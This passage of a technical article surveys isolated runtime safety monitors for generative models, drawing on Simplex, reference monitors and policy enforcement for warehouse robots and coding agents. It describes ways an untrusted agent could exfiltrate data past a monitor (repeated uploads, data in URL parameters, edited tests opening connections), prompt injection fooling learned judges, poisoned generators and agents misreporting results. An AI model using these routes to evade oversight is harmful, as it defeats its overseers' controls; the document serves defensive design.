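# Runtime safety monitors isolated from the generative model they guard

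## What an isolated safety monitor is

A runtime safety monitor is a component that decides, while a system is running, whether an action may take effect. Aircraft, industrial plants and operating systems have used such components for decades. One part of the system does useful, complicated work, and a smaller part stops it from causing harm. Engineers now apply the same design to generative models, large neural networks that learn from data to produce text, images or actions, because some of these models drive robots or run commands on computers. Nobody can currently prove that such a model will always act safely, and retraining can change its behaviour. An isolated monitor does not modify the model. It is small, stays the same when the model changes, and runs where the model cannot interfere with it. Its guarantee does not depend on any assumption about what the model outputs.

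### Two examples and their common structure

A warehouse robot carries bins along aisles where people also walk. A vision-language-action model drives it. This neural network takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motion commands several times a second. Because the robot could hit a person, a monitor reads a laser scanner and the wheel speeds, calculates whether the robot could still stop in time, and applies the brakes when the margin runs out. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a similar robot, a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They treat its neural network as untrustworthy by definition. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, while sensing, actuation, the monitor and a simple backup controller run in another on the same chip.

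The other example is a coding agent, a language model that works on a software project by issuing commands to a shell, the text interface of an operating system. The hazard is that confidential data leaves the machine. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's confidential server inventory and to upload a harmless status report to an outside site. The agent uploads the report, then copies the inventory over it and issues exactly the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and refuse the second, so it has to keep a record of where the confidential data has gone.

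| | Warehouse robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Vision-language-action model | Language model that writes shell commands |
| Action boundary | Interface to the motor controller | Interface to files, processes and the network |
| Monitor | Compares stopping distance with measured clearance | Tracks confidential data and checks each upload |
| Fallback | Braking | Rejecting the command and discarding its changes |
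| World | People, shelves, floor | Files, other programs, outside servers |

In both systems, the *guarded model*, which the designer treats as untrusted and replaceable, sends each action to the *action boundary*, the interface that all of the model's external effects must cross. There the *monitor* either allows the action or triggers the *fallback*, which is whatever happens when an action is refused. The *safety function* is the whole task of keeping the system out of a stated hazard. It includes the monitor, its sensors and its fallback, so it can fail even when the monitor is faultless, for example because a robot's laser scanner is dirty.

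Blocking a shell command keeps a coding agent from changing files, but blocking a robot's next command does not stop the robot if it is already rolling. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that obey a safety rule now from states in which the system can keep obeying it. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor of a physical system therefore has to step in while the fallback can still bring the system to a *safe state*, one it can reach and stay in without causing the hazard. For the robot, this means standing still with the brakes on.

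### Independence from the model's outputs

An isolated monitor guarantees that the system stays out of the stated hazard, whatever the guarded model outputs, as long as the sensors, the brakes, the processor and the monitor's code work as specified. The guarantee may rest on assumptions about anything on the monitor's side, but it may not assume that the model's outputs are good, usually good, or honest.

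Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give this idea an exact meaning for software agents. They write their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and they represent the model as a procedure with no body. Because the procedure has no content, the checker must allow for every return value of the declared type, and the proof goes through only if the checking layer behaves correctly for all of them. Let A be the set of actions that the model can request, and let Π(s, a, e, s′) be the safety policy, a condition on the state before a step, the requested action, the effect that the layer lets out and the state afterwards. The guarantee is then:

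for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … from A, and at every step i, Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds.

A refused action counts as a step with no effect. A model that chooses its outputs at random needs no special treatment, because the proof already covers every sequence it could produce.

For physical systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor and its fallback together as a function that takes the measured state x and the desired command u_des and returns u_act, the command sent to the machine. If u_act is safe for every u_des, the system is safe under any controller. Engineers then do not need to repeat the verification when they change the controller, and a more complex controller does not make verification harder. The controller can also be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over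 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A designer can make the monitor independent by having it ignore the model's outputs. The robot's monitor can read only clearance and speed, provided that it brakes early enough to keep the robot safe under the worst command the model could send before the next check. Alternatively, the monitor can read each output as untrusted input that could take any value. The robot can then pass closer to a shelf when the command turns it away, but the monitor must still be right when the command turns it toward the shelf. The coding agent's monitor must examine the command or its effects, because the confidential file can't be recovered once it has left. Nesti and colleagues allow both designs in their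 rover architecture, where the monitor watches the system's state and can also read the network's output or internal activations.

When a monitor reads the model's outputs, its safety guarantee can come to depend on an assumption about them. Suppose the robot's model also reports whether the aisle is empty, and the monitor raises the speed limit when the report says it is. The guarantee then depends on that report being true. It likewise depends on the model's confidence score if the monitor relaxes a check when the score is high.

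The phrase "any value" doesn't cover timing, concurrency, side channels or hardware behaviour, which Moon and Varshney note that their formal model omits. A model that sends only harmless values can still do damage if it uses up the processor time the monitor needs or writes into the monitor's memory. The guarantee therefore needs *isolation*, which is separation that stops the guarded model from altering, delaying or bypassing the monitor. It also needs *complete mediation*, the property that no effect reaches the world without passing through the monitor. Moon and Varshney call this property effect exclusivity and assume it without proof. A coding agent with a second, unmonitored network connection would violate it.

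### Permitted operations and restricted code

Designers sometimes describe such a system as having "fixed permitted operations", a phrase with two meanings that need separate names.

A *permitted operation* is a type of action that the boundary lets the guarded model request. Moon and Varshney tested their method on PocketFlow, a minimal software framework for building agents, with an interface of four action types. Their policy allows reads only inside one workspace folder, tool calls only from an approved list, and steps only up to a set limit. They argue that a narrower interface gives a stronger guarantee. If one of the permitted operations is "run any shell command", the list excludes almost nothing. Sistla and colleagues keep the shell but apply the policy to what each command does. Their monitor runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, observes its effects, and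 translates them into eleven basic actions, such as read, copy and upload. The policy then applies to those actions.

*Restricted code* is monitor code that keeps to a fixed instruction set, bounded memory access and bounded running time. These limits are meant to make the monitor's own program easy to analyse. A system can have a narrow action list without restricted code. For instance, Moon and Varshney's verified layer compiles to ordinary Python, and they exclude bugs in the Python runtime from its guarantee.

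### The reference monitor and Simplex

The security half of this design comes from a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of the users was malicious and could run any program at all, an assumption very close to letting a model output any value. The answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

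- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called the supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Penetration exercises had also succeeded against it. Anderson put little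 weight on such exercises as evidence that a system is secure, since a failed attack leaves its security unknown.

The size requirement is the hardest one for the coding agent. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the guarantee, and it is usually much larger than the monitor. Sistla and colleagues include the host operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy and the compiler in theirs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for monitoring software agents, classifies the operating system, network and hardware as trusted, the tools and the people who approve actions as partially trusted, and the model, its prompts, its memory and everything its tools return as untrusted. Moon and Varshney give a reason to be uneasy about trusting a whole kernel. The recently disclosed Copy Fail vulnerability,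 which lets an attacker gain higher privileges, had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade.

Anderson's concept assumes hardware that works or tolerates its own faults, and it only provides a way to refuse actions. The robot also needs a fallback, and that part of the design comes from control engineering. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories upgrade their control software without risking a shutdown. The usual protection, having several computers vote, did not help. If a factory upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted them and the improvement had no effect. If it upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the faulty computers outvoted the rest.

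Their Simplex architecture instead puts a simple trusted controller alongside the complex new one. The trusted unit handles all communication between the new controller and the rest of the system, so it can hold the new controller within safe limits. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep upright. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and they report that the changes could improve control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

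Crenshaw (2008) summarizes Sha's later account of Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice in industrial plants, the Black-Box Simplex architecture extends this principle to controllers whose internals are unavailable, as is the case with a generative model.

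### Fixed and learned monitors

Many developers of coding agents use a different kind of monitor, a second language model that reads each proposed command and judges whether it is safe. Any guarantee about such a learned monitor would have to assume that no output from the guarded model can mislead it, and nobody can prove that for a neural network of this size. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, can work on the monitor as well as on the agent.

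Sistla and colleagues compared a fixed monitor with a learned one on recorded runs of coding agents, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without. The fixed monitor blocked every attack and stopped 4.7% of the harmless runs. Such a stop is a *false intervention*, a refusal or fallback when the action would have been safe. The learned monitor was the Auto Mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. With its default rules, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it their own policy in writing, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour does not show on the command line, and it could give different verdicts on the same run.

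These results favour the fixed monitor less than the totals suggest. The researchers tested their own system with a policy they had written, and counted only runs in which the system could trace every action. On the larger of the two benchmarks, the learned monitor with the written policy caught 98.6% of the attacks and stopped 1.7% of the harmless runs, while the fixed monitor stopped 5.0% of the harmless runs. The judge also missed scripts partly because it lacked the fixed monitor's record of what each script did when it ran.

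The more lasting difference is that no formal monitor can read and understand content. Sistla and colleagues found that, among the runs outside the main comparison, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required such understanding. If an agent writes a subtle flaw into a payment program, the file operations look the same as those of an honest edit, but a language model may notice the flaw. The fixed monitor can also be too strict. When an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens confidential files, and the monitor has to treat them as read by the agent.

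Designers can use both kinds if they give them different powers. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes letting language models draft safety rules and predict trouble, but argues that enforcement must remain formal. A learned judge leaves the fixed guarantee intact as long as it can only add refusals and not overrule them, though it causes more false interventions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, the parts that detect a departure from permitted behaviour, because it could make them unverifiable. If the robot's monitor relied on a neural network to detect people, that network would be part of the trusted computing base. A laser scanner that measures distance to any object avoids this problem, but the robot would then brake for a cardboard box as readily as for a person.

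### The order of the design steps

The work begins with stating the hazard and listing the permitted operations, since a monitor can enforce only what someone has stated. The designer then chooses the monitor's rule and fallback, which includes deciding when the robot should switch to braking and what to track between the coding agent's commands. The next step is to isolate the monitor and restrict its code, which must happen before the proof because these choices determine what the proof must cover. The main tool at the proof stage is a *refinement proof*, which shows that a simpler specification allows every behaviour of an implementation.

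Tests of the complete system, including the guarded model, can then reveal wrong assumptions about sensors, timing and the action boundary, and show how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. An estimate of the remaining risk uses two quantities. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a component fails in a randomly chosen situation where it is needed. The *probability of imperfection* is the chance that a component contains any fault that could ever make it fail its safety requirement. This second quantity suits a monitor simple enough to be free of such faults. The last step is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

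## Choosing what to prevent and which actions to permit

### From hazard to rule

A designer starts with a harm to prevent, such as a robot injuring someone in an aisle or a coding agent sending confidential data off the machine. Detecting the harm itself would be too late, so the designer finds the last point at which the system can still refuse the action that leads to it, and writes a condition on what the monitor can observe at that point. For the robot, this is the last moment at which braking would stop it short of the person, and the monitor checks clearance and speed. For the coding agent, it is the moment before data enters a network connection, and the monitor checks the destination and the record of which files contain confidential data.

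Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, made this translation for a road junction. The harm is a collision between vehicles from conflicting directions. The controller cannot observe whether a driver is going to stop, but it controls the lamps and has a clock. The main rule is that at least one light must be red for every pair of conflicting directions. Two timing rules account for driver behavior. A light must stay yellow for a set time before it turns red, and all conflicting lights must have been red for a set time before a light turns green. The traffic standard behind the example also sets a minimum green time, but Ammann treats that as a functional requirement and leaves it out of the safety requirements.

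Traffic lights have a separate hardware unit that watches the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights when it detects a fault. Because the unit has to suit every junction, it enforces a single minimum delay of 2.6 seconds. If a traffic engineer specifies four seconds of yellow and two seconds of red clearance for one direction, conflicting traffic should wait six seconds, but the hardware unit would allow a change after five. A monitor inside the controller has the engineer's figures, so it would block the early change. But only the hardware unit can detect a short circuit that lights two green lamps at once. Ammann recommends using both. A check placed later in the chain can catch failures from more causes, but it usually has less information about what the situation requires.

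The traffic-light design follows an argument by Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, which asks whether the small kernels that enforce security could enforce safety as well. Rushby concluded that they can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, meaning cases where the system does something harmful. They give no such guarantee against faults of omission, where it fails to do something useful. As Ammann restates the argument, a kernel can enforce a safety condition P only if the variables in P are under the kernel's control, and only if nothing outside the kernel can make P false. Formally, with op* standing for all finite sequences of operations inside or outside the kernel:

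for every α in op*, P(α) holds.

This has the same form as the guarantee for software agents in the previous section. Wika and Knight point out in *A Safety Kernel Architecture* that a kernel is appealing in practice because engineers can verify it instead of a large body of application software.

The requirement about control is hard to meet for the robot because its clearance shrinks when a person steps into the aisle, which no monitor controls. Ammann's example of a nuclear reactor suggests a solution. The software cannot control the reactor's temperature directly, so the rule relates an input to an output by requiring the software to issue a shutdown command within a set interval after a sensor reading passes its threshold. Similarly, the robot's monitor can guarantee that it issues a brake command within one control cycle whenever the measured clearance falls below the stopping distance.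 Whether this prevents an injury depends on how fast people move and how well the brakes work, and the designer has to state and justify those assumptions separately.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. A run is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so it has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Write p(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule". An enforceable rule then has to meet three requirements:

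- It judges each run by itself. A system obeys the rule exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
- If p is false for a finite run, it is false for every continuation of that run. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop before they happen.
- If p is false for an infinite run, it is already false for some finite initial part. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a moment at which to halt the program.

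Rules that meet these requirements are *safety properties*, which state that nothing bad happens. If a rule is not a safety property, no halting monitor can enforce exactly that rule.

Schneider's simplest example, a rule that the program may not send messages after it has read a file, suits the coding agent. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and moves to the second when the program reads a file. That state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. In practice a designer would write several such rules and run their monitors side by side. Together the monitors enforce every rule, because halting more runs never breaks a safety property.

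Some desirable rules fall outside this class. Suppose a shop must deliver whatever a customer has paid for. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else after payment, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because a shop that stops working has taken no forbidden step. Schneider thus reaches Rushby's distinction between commission and omission, but derives it from the requirements above rather than from the workings of a particular kernel.

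The deadline "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it, since time keeps passing after the halt. Halting would work if the rule counted program steps instead of seconds. The robot presents the same difficulty because it keeps rolling after its commands are cut off. Its monitor can meet the braking deadline only by sending the brake command itself, and only if the guarded model cannot delay that command.

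A monitor cannot enforce a ban on information flow exactly either, because it sees only the run that took place. Suppose the coding agent reads a confidential inventory and then uploads a status report that contains none of the inventory's text. The report may still reveal something if the agent chose its wording according to what the inventory contained. Checking this would require knowing what the agent would have written had the inventory been different. Schneider notes that monitors sold as preventing information flow enforce a stricter rule that implies its absence. The ban on sending after any file read is one such rule, provided the monitor recognises every way of sending. The monitor described earlier that tracks confidential data enforces a more selective one. A stricter rule always forbids some harmless runs too, and at the extreme, a rule that forbids every run is perfectly safe.

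### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Halting is a crude response, and real monitors often do more. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed monitors that can also suppress an action the program requests or insert one it did not request. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that every run it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Wrongly intervening on such a run therefore violates transparency. If the rule is a proxy that is stricter than the real aim, a monitor can be transparent with respect to the rule and still stop harmless work.

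A monitor that can hold back actions and release them later can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose a coding agent may change a shared repository only in complete batches that end with a passing test run. An agent that has edited two of five files has violated the rule, but it can still repair the violation by finishing the batch. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop it at the first edit. A monitor that can hold back actions reports each edit to the agent as accepted, then releases the whole batch once the tests pass.

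Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for infinite renewal properties, provided that the monitor can decide whether any finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing is allowed. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. Every safety property qualifies. So do rules about transactions, such as the batch rule, because the run so far obeys the rule each time a transaction completes. The rule "every connection that the agent opens must eventually close" does not qualify. An agent can open connection 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2 and continue like this forever. Each connection eventually closes, but they are never all closed at the same time, so a monitor that waits for them all to close would wait forever.

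The technique also needs actions that the monitor can hold back without the program detecting it. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor can't hold back a message until it sees how the program handles the reply, because no reply comes until the message is sent. Actions whose effect depends on their timing are just as hard to postpone. The coding agent's monitor can keep file edits in a temporary layer and discard them if necessary, but it has to decide on uploads immediately. The robot's monitor can hold back almost nothing, since a steering command released two seconds late may be worse than none. It is useful because it can insert a braking action.

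### Truthfulness and manipulation

A monitor of this kind can't enforce truthfulness in general, although people who deploy language models would like it to. Truthfulness formally looks like a safety property, since a false statement is a bad event that no later message can undo, but the monitor has no reliable way to decide whether a given run violates it. If the coding agent reports that a payment module is ready for release, the monitor would have to interpret the sentence and establish the facts about the module, and it can't control or reliably observe either the meaning or the facts.

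When a monitor can't enforce a whole aim, a designer can sometimes have it enforce a small part. Suppose the agent reports test results through an action with a single field, and the monitor fills in that field from its own record of the test run. The agent then can't misreport the result through that action, though it can still misreport anything it writes as free text.

Manipulation is even harder to monitor because, as with information flow, detecting it requires comparing the actual run with runs that never happened. Whether a message manipulates its reader depends partly on what the reader would have believed or chosen without it. The same true sentence about a deadline may inform one reader and put unfair pressure on another. Here too, a monitor can enforce a stricter substitute, such as allowing only messages from a fixed set of templates. That removes much of the reason for using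 a language model, and the model could still mislead people by choosing which template to send and when.

### Letting the model propose and a mediator commit

A permitted action can still be the wrong one. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) address this problem for device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls disks and other hardware. The drivers they consider are generated by a language model from a specification and regenerated for each machine. They assume that the generator may be hostile, for example because an attacker has poisoned its training data, and that nobody can undo the driver's effects. In their proposal, the generated driver only plans actions, and only a fixed, handwritten mediator, which serves as the monitor, can act on the device.

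A disk write goes through five steps:

1. The operating system's kernel sends its request to the mediator, which keeps a copy and passes the request to the driver.
2. The driver asks to observe the state it needs, such as which slots in the device's queue are free. The mediator returns that state with a token that the driver cannot forge. The token belongs to this request and this version of the state, and it expires.
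3. The driver proposes one device command and hands back the token.
4. The mediator takes a lock, so that it handles one commit at a time, and checks the token and the command. The operation, block address, length and memory buffer must match its stored copy of the request. The driver may choose only the queue slot, from among the free ones. The token is now spent, whether or not the proposal passes.
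5. If the proposal passes, the mediator carries out the command itself, reads the device's actual result, updates its own record and reports to the kernel. The specification lists the possible results of a write in advance as success, a device error and a partial write.

Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks, 100 to 107, from memory buffer B, but the driver's proposed write, with the same length and buffer, starts at block 200. This would overwrite other data on the disk, and generating a better driver afterwards would not restore that data.

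The mediator catches the error by comparing 200 with 100, and blocks the operation before the device receives anything. Other safeguards can miss it. The IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device may access, checks only that the device reads from an authorised buffer. Buffer B is authorised, and the IOMMU never receives a block address. The usual device-safety monitor misses the error because block 200 is a legal address and the monitor has no copy of the kernel's request to compare it with. Tests before deployment miss it if none of them used the address that triggers the fault.

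The check works because the kernel's request is exact and comes from a trusted source. A warehouse order that names a bin and a destination is just as exact, so a mediator with a barcode reader could stop the robot from lifting the wrong bin. But when a user asks a coding agent to "fix the failing login test", no fixed comparison can establish whether an edit does that. Most rules for a coding agent will therefore govern which actions it may take, with exact checks only where someone supplies an exact value, such as the repository where the agent should send its changes.

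Hu and colleagues say an implementation should claim that every sequence of effects the mediator commits is the beginning of some sequence the specification allows. They exclude availability from this claim, because a hostile driver can propose nothing or always choose the worst permitted slot. They also exclude timing channels and mistakes in the specification, which the mediator would enforce as written. Theirs is a position paper with no implementation, measurements or machine-checked proof.

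### Six conditions for mediation

The design does not work for every kind of effect. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for it to work and illustrate several failures with a file system whose mediator operates at too low a level, that of raw writes to disk blocks.

- *Legibility* means that the mediator can tell from a single effect which operation it belongs to. A raw write to a directory block fails this condition, since it could be part of creating a directory, removing one or renaming a file, or it could be corruption.
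- *Spec-input observability* means that the mediator can see everything on which the rule depends. Whether a user may create a directory depends on that user's credentials, which are no longer present at the level of raw block writes.
- *Correlatability* means that the mediator can group effects into operations and put them in order. When several file operations run at once, their unlabelled writes to shared structures mix together, and the mediator cannot tell which write belongs to which operation.
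- *Completeness* is the complete mediation described in the previous section. It fails if the generated driver shares writable memory with the host, because the driver can then change the host's state without proposing anything.
- *Outcome enumerability* means that the specification lists every result an action can have. If a device returns a result that is not on the list, the mediator has to guess what state the device is now in.
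- *Explicit durability* means that the component has to request permanent storage as a separate action. A successful write shows only that the data reached the device, and a crash may still destroy it. If permanence depends implicitly on the order of writes, the mediator has to reconstruct that order and keep a crash-proof record of its own.

The interface determines whether effects can be interpreted, whether the rule's inputs are visible, and whether effects can be grouped. Hu and colleagues treat completeness, outcomes, durability and the ordering of effects as engineering problems that arise at any interface. The commit lock keeps effects in order. They advise mediating at the interface whose terms the specification uses. A mediator below that level has to reconstruct the information that the lower level discarded, and it ends up containing much of the code it was meant to check.

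The conditions also apply to the coding agent. A command that runs build.py is not legible, because its text does not reveal what the script does. An upload that times out has an uncertain outcome, since the data may or may not have arrived. The specification should list "unknown" as a possible result, and the monitor should treat the data as having left whenever that result occurs.

### Why the guarantee survives regeneration

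An alternative is to prove the generated driver correct before running it. Hu and colleagues accept that this can work in principle, and that a system verified down to a trusted machine model needs no mediator. They object that a proof applies to only one program. Each time the language model generates a new driver, someone has to produce a new proof, carry it through compilation and check that the running program is the one the proof describes. A hostile generator need not supply a proof. If the proof's model of the hardware is incomplete, the proof can fail without warning, and the driver carries out the harmful effect anyway.

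The mediator checks each command against the specification, which stays the same when the driver changes. A new driver therefore gains no new authority, and nobody has to repeat work on the mediator. If a new driver needs a new kind of action, however, both the specification and the mediator have to change.

Hu and colleagues do not claim that their mediator contains less trusted code than a verified driver would need. They leave open how large the mediator would be, how much delay the lock would add and how often a driver's plan would be out of date by the time the driver proposed it. If the mediator had to grow along with the drivers, they would take that as a sign that its interface was at the wrong level. They still consider proofs about generated code useful, because a driver that usually proposes correct commands gets more work done.

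### How the width of the interface affects the guarantee

Schneider's rule against sending after a file read prevents leaks only if the monitor's definition of "send" includes every way the program can send anything. Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. How hard it is to find them all depends largely on the design of the action list. The table compares two interfaces for the coding agent.

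| | Short typed list | General shell |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a request | For example, upload(file, destination), with three approved destinations | Any text that the shell accepts |
| Ways to send data | The upload action | Network tools, version control, package installers and any program the agent writes |
| What the request reveals | The file and where it will go | Often very little, because the effects depend on other files and programs |
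| What the designer must get right | One rule for each action type, checked over every order of actions | An account of every effect that any program on the machine could have |
| Main cost | The agent cannot do tasks outside the list | The monitor is larger and its guarantee rests on more assumptions |

The number of action types is a poor measure of how much a list permits, since a single entry that runs any command makes the list's other limits ineffective. Less obviously, a run_tests action has the same effect if the agent can edit the tests, because it can write one that opens a network connection. The designer has to run the tests without network access or treat run_tests as an action that can send data out. Parameters matter too. If the upload action accepts any web address, the agent can put confidential data in the address itself.

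A narrow list of permitted actions still allows harmful combinations, such as the two identical uploads in the server-inventory example, so the rule has to cover sequences as well as single actions.

Schneider gives another reason to define actions in the application's terms. The principle of least privilege gives each program only the access its task requires, but rules about the operating system's files and connections are coarse and often only approximate what the designer wants. "The agent may publish the test report to the project page" is a tighter permission than "the agent may write to the network". Designers can also prove more about a system that offers the narrower action, as a later section shows with a proof for an interface of four actions. Designers who cannot give up the shell have to write policies governing what its commands do, which the section on software agents covers.

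The best level for checking the robot depends on the rule. Wheel-speed commands are a very wide interface for a rule about which bin the robot should fetch, because no single command reveals the task. They are the right interface for a rule about collisions, because stopping distance depends on speed. A robot with both kinds of rule may need two checks, one on the task it accepts and another on its wheel commands.

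### The objection that one layer is never enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single enforcement layer is adequate for language-model agents, however well built. They divide safety into three parts: whether a plan matches the user's intent and the applicable policies, whether the system is certified to operate in its current surroundings, and whether its motion is safe. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 without disturbing anyone's rest. The system can check the plan against the rest hours before the robot moves, but it needs the robot's sensors to detect that a clinical procedure has closed Room 15. It can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only while the robot is driving.

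The argument depends on when this information becomes available. A single check before the robot moves would have to rely on guesses about the state of the corridor and the rooms. If the check on the surroundings were merged with the control loop, its result would change at every step, and the controller would have no stable assumption to rely on. A single component that checked the plan first and the motion later would really be two layers, and would still leave the surroundings unchecked. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that three separately certified layers are the minimum. They also cite agents' poor results on safety benchmarks, which they say are consistent with the argument but do not prove it.

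Their appendix states the claim more cautiously than their title does. They argue that a design needs all three stages to check intent before acting, check the surroundings from actual observations and check motion while it happens. They do not claim that certification in a single layer is logically impossible under every definition of safety. The argument is persuasive for a system that promises all three checks. A monitor that only blocks forbidden commands does not make the care robot safe in every sense.

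A narrower monitor might guarantee only that the robot brakes in time for any obstacle its scanner detects. This guarantee does not depend on whether the plan matches the caregiver's wishes, so the monitor does not need to check intent. Similarly, the F-16 system from the previous section keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground regardless of the flight's purpose.

The objection is valid for the narrow monitor's assumptions. A stopping distance measured on a dry floor is wrong on a wet one, so even this limited claim depends on the surroundings. The designer can add a check on the state of the floor, as Bensalem and colleagues would advise, or calculate with the worst floor the robot could meet. They reject such worst-case bounds as too restrictive, but they give no measurements, and how much the bounds restrict the robot varies from case to case. Braking distance grows with the square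 of speed. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot has to drive about 29% slower to stop in the same distance, ignoring the brakes' reaction time, which many warehouses could accept. A worst-case assumption about where people might step out could slow the robot far more.

The two approaches also differ in what happens when the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues express safety as the product of each layer's probability of success, given that the earlier layers succeeded. With illustrative figures for the care robot, they obtain 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857, which would leave about one run in seven unsafe. They say engineers must re-estimate these probabilities whenever the language model changes. The braking claim does not depend on the model, so it still holds after a change, although the scanner and brakes have their own failure rates. Bensalem and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no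 guarantee wherever one is achievable, and doubt only that a whole system can have one.

The care robot could therefore brake correctly for every resident and still enter Room 15 during the procedure. To prevent that, a designer has to name it as a separate hazard and write another rule, such as one that compares the robot's measured position with a list of closed rooms kept by staff.

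## Designing the monitor and fallback for a physical controller

A robot's monitor must trigger the fallback early enough for the robot to brake before hitting something, but not so early that the robot keeps stopping when nobody is in danger. The Simplex architecture, which uses a simple, trusted controller as the fallback, lets designers calculate when to trigger it.

### The Simplex decision

If the monitor only checks whether the robot will hit something before the next check, it can allow a command even when the robot is too close to stop. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 2 m/s toward a pallet 0.8 m away, and the monitor checks every 0.1 s. The monitor would allow the command, because the robot will still be almost 0.6 m from the pallet at the next check. But if the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second, it needs 1 m to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the pallet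 at about 0.9 m/s.

The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe from the next state onward. The states from which it could do so form the *recoverable set*. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set for one particular fallback. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows s when the machine carries out action a, β(s) for the action that the fallback chooses in state s, and U for the set of unsafe states. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states with two properties:

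- No state in R is in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The second property means that the fallback never takes the system out of R, so the system stays safe while the fallback is in control. R depends on what the fallback can do. If the fallback can only brake, R excludes states where the robot would have to swerve to miss the pallet. A simple fallback usually covers only part of the viability kernel, which is Hobbs and colleagues' term for the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe.

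The *switching condition* tells the monitor when to use the fallback. It has to be true whenever f(s, a) is outside R. A single check takes five steps:

1. The monitor measures the state and allows for the worst sensor error.
2. It reads the model's proposed command, or assumes the worst command the model could send.
3. It calculates every state the machine could reach before a decision at the next check could take effect.
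4. If all of these states are in R, it passes the command to the motors.
5. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

Step 5 works because the previous check allowed a command only if the fallback could still recover from whatever state resulted. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R. This argument holds regardless of the quality of the commands, and a later section describes machine-checked proofs of it.

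Phan and colleagues give three ways to carry out step 3. The monitor can shrink R by the furthest the state could move in one time step, whatever the command. If the machine responds predictably, the monitor can simulate the command for one step. If it does not, the monitor can calculate every state that might follow.

### The stopping distance of the warehouse robot

For a robot that can only brake, the recoverable set comes down to a distance. Let v be the speed, a the worst-case acceleration, τ the delay before the brakes take effect, b the braking deceleration and e the sensor error. The clearance the robot needs is:

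D(v) = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b) + e

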